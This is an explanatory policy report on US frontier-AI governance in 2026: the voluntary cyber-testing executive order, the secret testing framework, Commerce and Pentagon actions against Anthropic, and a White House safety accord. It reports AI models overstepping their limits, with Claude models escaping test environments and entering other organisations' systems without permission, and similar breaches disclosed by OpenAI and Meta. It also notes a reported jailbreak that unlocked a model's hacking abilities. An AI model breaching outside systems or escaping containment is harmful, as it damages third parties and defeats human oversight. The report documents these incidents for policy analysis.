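Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 at an Oval Office event with technology executives. He cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

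The order's text changed little during Trump's delay. Apart from the commerce secretary's new consulting role, the only notable difference BGR identified was the cut in the government's access from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Frontier developers often overtake one another within months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a new model's time in the lead.

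Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that both the May draft and the signed order describe the framework as voluntary and disclaim any licensing or preclearance system. The draft had no licensing requirement for Trump to remove, although some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", which suggests preclearance.

### The order step by step

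Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, describes the testing programme. Trump gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set it up.

1. Benchmarks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own.
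2. Threshold. The director of the NSA decides at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science assistant and the head of CISA. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. Access. The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
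4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose outside organisations that will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order does not say how to choose them.
5. No licence. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe them as running up to the model's public release. The order does not require a developer to fix anything that the testers find, or to delay a release while they finish.

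The disclaimer about licences is also narrow. Officials cannot use section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but they can still use their powers under other laws, including export controls. Tech Policy Press overstated the disclaimer's effect when it wrote that the text "explicitly forbids" an FDA-style approach, since a later order or statute could create one.

The order does not mention CAISI, although the office is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government for testing. It gives Commerce a consulting role through the director of NIST instead. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Syzov, citing CNBC, noted that CAISI was not among the agencies named as participants. CAISI still has its agreements with developers, which cover biological and chemical risks that the new cyber benchmarks do not measure.

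### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary tests, but gave no details about the metrics or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, and had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies had sent edits to an earlier draft. But at the meeting, officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, so participants have had to rely largely on memory (Axios, 2026, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*).

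Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't explain either criterion. One source later told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. This definition is much vaguer than the measured threshold Trump had ordered, though the NSA may have a precise, classified one.

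During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to test the product customers will use, since an early version may behave differently.

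But some of the danger arises earlier, so a review of a nearly finished model could come too late to prevent it. In the days before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had done the same during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Axios found that the framework also had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

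The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was promoting American open-source AI abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A review might slow down American developers of open models, who compete with cheap and increasingly capable Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The exclusion is still hard to defend on security grounds, because if someone discovers a danger after release, a company can cut off access to a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

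The administration has not published a list of participants. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

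Oversight of the programme has since become more concentrated. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November Clayton, who already led the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, was due to take over the White House cyber office temporarily. The NSA director must consult the head of that office, among other officials, about which models to cover.

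### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an early test of the voluntary testing framework. OpenAI had rated the model "critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's own safety framework and one no earlier model had reached. On September 2, with the model close to release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was interviewing him at a G20 event in North Carolina. OpenAI had released Astra by September 9.

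| Step | What is public about Astra |
|---|---|
| The NSA decides whether the model is covered | OpenAI's own "critical" rating, but no published NSA decision |
| The government gets access for up to 30 days | Altman confirmed a review; its length and results are not public |
| OpenAI and the government choose trusted partners | No published list |
| OpenAI releases the model | Released by September 9 |

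If the review began just after the August 4 meeting and lasted the full 30 days, it would have ended on September 3, which fits the release date. It could also have begun earlier, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Altman's praise is weak evidence that the tests were rigorous, because a chief executive who needs the government's goodwill has little reason to criticise its review in front of the commerce secretary. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found any problems or whether OpenAI fixed them.

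### What a company risks by declining

The order sets no penalty for staying out of the programme. The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objected that a company cannot refuse the label even if it declines to hand over its model. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA decides which models are covered using a benchmark that companies cannot see or contest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also warned that developers have limited ability to challenge the label. It is unclear how much this matters. The NSA would find it hard to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help, and the label creates no legal duty. But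 officials could cite it when they use other powers, and customers might treat it as a warning.

A company's greater worry is what the government could do outside the programme. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the administration had approved (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI's executives acknowledged at a briefing that the framework did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company describing the delay as "the strongest path to broader availability", and Fortune (2026) reported that it called the arrangement voluntary. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The German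 broadcaster DW reported the wider release in early July.

Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have chosen to wait for fear of something worse. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which took two new models offline. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and that he warned the department could reimpose them. Anthropic can still legally decline to join the testing programme, but doing so might break the terms on which Lutnick lifted the restrictions.

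Many smaller developers with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out, Axios reported. Semafor noted that a company that officials had not briefed would have to decide, without knowing the rules, whether to join. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own safety tests.

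Pressure could also make developers less willing to cooperate. After the action against Anthropic, a legal expert asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a developer would cooperate with government testing that it believed was inaccurate and that could lead to such severe action. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague at the Abundance Institute, predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", as Tom's Hardware reported. If a major developer withdrew, the government could miss the models it most wants to examine, a gap that the Congressional Research Service also identified. No frontier developer has publicly refused, so the consequences of refusing are still unknown. Testing is voluntary under the order, but companies have good reason to doubt that they can refuse safely.

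### Can secret tests be trusted?

Critics of the programme's secrecy mainly worry that the tests may be wrong and that officials may use them to play favourites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on the first worry. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside experts to catch mistakes. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through, while one set too low would burden harmless ones, and the public would be unable to notice either error.

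The second worry is that the government could control who gets early access. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together create "a de facto gating mechanism". Nolan reported critics' fear that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Since the government helps choose the trusted partners, it could give some banks or software companies more time than their competitors to find and fix flaws, or reward companies for political loyalty. There is no public evidence that it has done so through this programme, but such favouritism would be hard to detect without published criteria.

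The security case for keeping the benchmarks secret is strong. A realistic test of hacking ability may include unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA uses against foreign targets, and publishing these would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores less informative. A detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or help criminals choose which model to steal. Theft remains a risk even if the government keeps this information secret. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

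These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. Trump's order makes the benchmarking process classified but does not require secrecy for the rest. The administration could publish a general definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners and the number of reviews it has completed without revealing test questions. It could also tell companies whether and how they can appeal. Officials might object that even a general definition would help developers design models to fall just outside it, but this is a weak objection to publishing the criteria for partners.

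The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluation standards in secure facilities, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decisions. This would add time and expense, but the centres already have the necessary staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, since many work for the Defense Department, which also runs the NSA. They could plausibly catch a badly designed benchmark, but would be less able to stop officials from misusing a good one.

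## Government orders aimed at one company

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used powers that Congress had created for other purposes against a single frontier developer, Anthropic. In February and March, the White House and the Pentagon tried to cut the company off from federal work because it would not let the military use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline for everyone. Commerce withdrew its order within three weeks, but the Pentagon dispute was still in court in November.

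### How such an order differs from a rule

A company-specific order uses a power meant for something else to pressure a named developer, instead of setting a general rule. Ordinary rulemaking protects a company by giving it notice, stated reasons, the same treatment as its competitors, and an appeal to a court.

Officials sometimes have good grounds for skipping these steps. Public notice takes months, and describing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. Skipping a step therefore does not prove that officials abused their power, but it makes abuse harder to detect, because outsiders would normally examine the notice, the reasons and the treatment of rivals.

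### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and was available only to selected users.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a specified export. Published regulations list many of the goods and destinations that require a licence. An is-informed letter covers a risk that the lists miss, and the company that receives it must apply for a licence or stop the export. Commerce does not publish these letters. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers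 in China, and they often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The letter also applied to "deemed exports". Under this doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it.

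Anthropic therefore had to cut off foreign customers in America and its own foreign employees. It said it was not technically feasible to block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer's location does not reveal their citizenship, and many people reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or an automated agent, so one American account may serve users of many nationalities. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its older ones running.

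### The security finding

Officials acted on a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, wrote that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable's protections. The bypass reportedly unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

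Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much smaller problem, in which the technique amounted to little more than giving the model a particular body of code and asking it to fix the flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which would unlock most of a model's hacking skills, and said no tester had yet found a universal one for Fable.

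Running the same technique on Fable and its competitors could test the two accounts against each other, but the government has published no such comparison. According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Outside opinion tended to favor Anthropic. In its version of the same Reuters story, iTnews reported that more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Their view deserves some weight, although many of them presumably wanted to use the model again for their own defensive work.

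### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. Fable, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but its users were organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

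Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* lists what the company had promised:

- new classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests, covering more cybersecurity tasks;
- access for the government to models and their safeguards before release;
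- information about jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and other resources for joint research.

Anthropic warned that the new filters would send some routine coding and debugging to an older model until it could reduce the false alarms. It also said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Such a method might have helped everyone in early June.

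Fox Business noted that it was unclear which change had persuaded officials. The filters directly address the reported flaw, but access to future models does not, and such access was supposed to be voluntary under the June 2 executive order. Lutnick also announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the June 2 order had disclaimed any such approval system.

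### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching a military intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia.

The first objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive,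 since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports had covered a model's weights, but not the model as a service. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws on technology transfer to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

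The letter's scope is harder still to defend, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an awkward basis for stopping a Canadian accountant, or an Anthropic engineer from France, from using a chatbot. In a letter of June 18, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

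The government's best argument is that if a foreign agent asks a model for working attack code and receives it, something of military value has left the country, even if the weights have not. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. Commerce could add that a spy could use an allied passport or an American company's account to get around a ban limited to a few countries. Judges would probably be cautious about second-guessing these judgments. Congress exempted the 2018 act's export controls from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so challengers are left to argue mainly that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution.

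Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls removed most of what a court could have ordered in the customer's favour, so Commerce's legal theory is likely to remain untested until the department uses it again. The objections look stronger than Commerce's case on the text of the rules, particularly the objection to the worldwide scope, but a company whose main product is offline cannot wait a year for a court to confirm them.

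### What the Pentagon demanded

The Pentagon dispute began with a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military was using the model. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes most of them as undisputed.

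In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The demand therefore applied to all the department's AI suppliers, though the penalties that followed targeted only Anthropic.

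Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

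Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access that the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media. The administration imposed three penalties:

- Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
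- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work that had nothing to do with defence.
- In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which excluded its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them.

Federal agencies began removing Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and the company estimated that the full penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant, and a judge suspended most of the penalties after a month, so its accuracy is unknown.

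### The Pentagon's reasons

The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

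The Pentagon's case rested partly on practical concerns. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander might reasonably object to having to call a supplier in an emergency. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

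The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended the designation after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

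In court, the Justice Department retreated from the broadest version of the ban. It said contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. It later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors, but would not agree to an injunction against it.

### Two courts, two answers

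Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the two statutes send challengers to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a company has 60 days to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged everything else in a California district court.

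| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's and Hegseth's directives; designation under a 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 act |
| First ruling | March 26: suspends the penalties | April 8: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Government appeal expected in late August | Request for a rehearing pending in November |

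In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office instead of the department's under secretary for intelligence.

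Lin gave particular weight to how the government had behaved. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would have done neither. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

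The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. When the judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war (quoted by MeriTalk). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

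The wording of the statutes may explain some of the difference, since the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product. But the judges also disagreed about the technology. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests every new version. At the May hearing Katsas was more interested in the next model than the current one, since the military will need replacements every few months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin's answer was that the Pentagon decides whether to install each replacement. The government's reply, that tests may miss a hidden change in an opaque system, is technically plausible. But it applies to every AI supplier, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on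 whether the company can be trusted.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

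The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. A future administration could therefore punish a developer with less legal risk through the 2018 act than through a president's social media post.

### Federal stakes and the NSA's request

The government could also gain influence over a developer by owning part of it. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Federal stakes in AI developers remain a proposal. Supporters can argue that taxpayers should share in profits that public money and infrastructure help to create. But the government would then own part of a company while testing its models, buying its services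 and deciding whether to restrict its competitors. Non-voting shares would limit the government's control but still give it a financial interest in favouring the company. Unlike a letter from Lutnick, a stake would also outlast the officials who negotiated it.

The most recent episode involves two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both had told the government about weaknesses their models had helped find. On December 5 they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards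 to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The NSA's request is not legally binding. The agency has an obvious security reason for it, because codes protect bank transfers as well as state secrets, but it also breaks foreign codes and might prefer that some weaknesses stay unknown. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. The companies' response suggests that they felt able to decline at least part of the request, though after June neither could be sure that the government would accept a refusal.

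### Emergency power or political leverage?

The Pentagon's narrow decision to stop using Claude has a legitimate explanation. A military that cannot accept a supplier's terms should find another supplier, and an appeals court has accepted the Pentagon's security reasoning. The wider penalties are much easier to explain as leverage. Hegseth had threatened to impose them if the company refused a contract term, Trump extended them to agencies with no role in defence, and the government's own lawyers could find no statute authorizing the boycott. Michael was still trying to close the deal after the company had supposedly become an unacceptable risk.

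The June letter is more ambiguous. The models' hacking ability was real, and Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public for that reason. Commerce first restored access for users with the strongest case for using the models defensively, then lifted the remaining restrictions once Anthropic had added filters. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models in June at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution rather than making a request. The administration did not publish its reasons, which encouraged speculation, reported by Just Security, that it was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute.

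A hasty response to a real fear seems the more likely explanation for the letter, but not by much. Commerce may also have lacked a better tool. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, the department might have no option but one-off private directives. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Whatever Lutnick's motive, the order worked as leverage, because Anthropic ended up committed to giving the government early access to its models.

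Several kinds of evidence could settle the question:

- Test results: if the reported technique unlocked abilities in Fable that rival models lacked, the emergency was probably genuine. If GPT-5.5 performed as well, officials would need to explain why they left it alone.
- The order of events inside Commerce: a technical assessment dated before June 12 would support the department, while one written afterwards would resemble the Michael memo.
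- Officials' messages: references to the Pentagon dispute, to Anthropic's politics or to its criticism of the administration would point to leverage.
- The reason for the reversal: if the government retested Fable with its new filters before June 30, security probably drove the decision. If it did not, the promises of cooperation may have mattered more.
- The next serious jailbreak: a similar flaw in a model from a company on better terms with the White House would show whether Commerce applies the same standard.

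Much of this evidence is in government files. The Pentagon's records became public because Anthropic sued and a judge examined them. The company never challenged the June letter in court. The Democratic committee chairs who take over in January 2027 could demand the Commerce documents.

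## The September 2026 accord and self-policing by AI companies

By September 2026 the administration was secretly reviewing some frontier models and had restricted one company's products by letter, but it had never set out what every frontier developer should do to keep its models safe. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on model safety at the White House. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

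### What self-policing means

Self-policing is easy to confuse with two arrangements that give the government more power.

- Self-policing: a company writes its own safety rules, checks whether it follows them, and decides what to do about a breach.
- Audited self-regulation: a private body applies the rules, but a government agency can review its work and step in. The law professor Douglas Michael defined the term in roughly this way in a 1995 article on federal agencies. American stockbrokers work under such a system. Their industry body, FINRA, writes rules and fines members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and hears appeals.
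- Regulation based on company reports: the law tells companies what to disclose, and the government can punish a company that lies or stays silent. Biden's reporting duties and California's SB 53 both work this way.

The accord provides for an outside auditor, but each company hires its own, and no agency has the job of reviewing the auditor's work. This makes the accord closer to self-policing with a paid outside check than to audited self-regulation. Trump also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would be a stronger system, since rivals have both the expertise and the motive to find fault. However, the signatories agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, and they gained no right to inspect one another.

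### The text, clause by clause

The document has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text. Most coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence", and on the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to do the same, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains that the phrase refers to AI in general, so the accord is not limited to future systems that are smarter than people.

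Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

The opening declares that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories then commit to four "layers of controls and audits":

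1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. These employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
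3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. This outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking responds to breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. The clause also covers models that escape human control, a danger largely missing from the 2025 action plan and the June 2026 testing order.

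The words "or evaluator" in the third step give companies a lot of discretion. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator usually tests what a model can do. Under a loose reading, a company could comply by paying for a few model tests, although the rest of the sentence calls for an assessment of the controls. The first step is also difficult to apply to open-weight models, which Nvidia and others publish, because a company cannot monitor a model's deployment once other people run it on their own machines.

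Near the end of the accord, the signatories write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They add that they are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the line about legislation a "vague reference" that preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime. The six companies have also agreed in writing that these steps are "critical", so they would find it awkward to call a bill containing the same steps unworkable. But none of them promised to support such a bill, and opponents in Congress blocked a bill on mandatory reviews the same day.

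The participants disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, called the accord "a start" and said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took as declaring mission accomplished. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

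### What the accord leaves out

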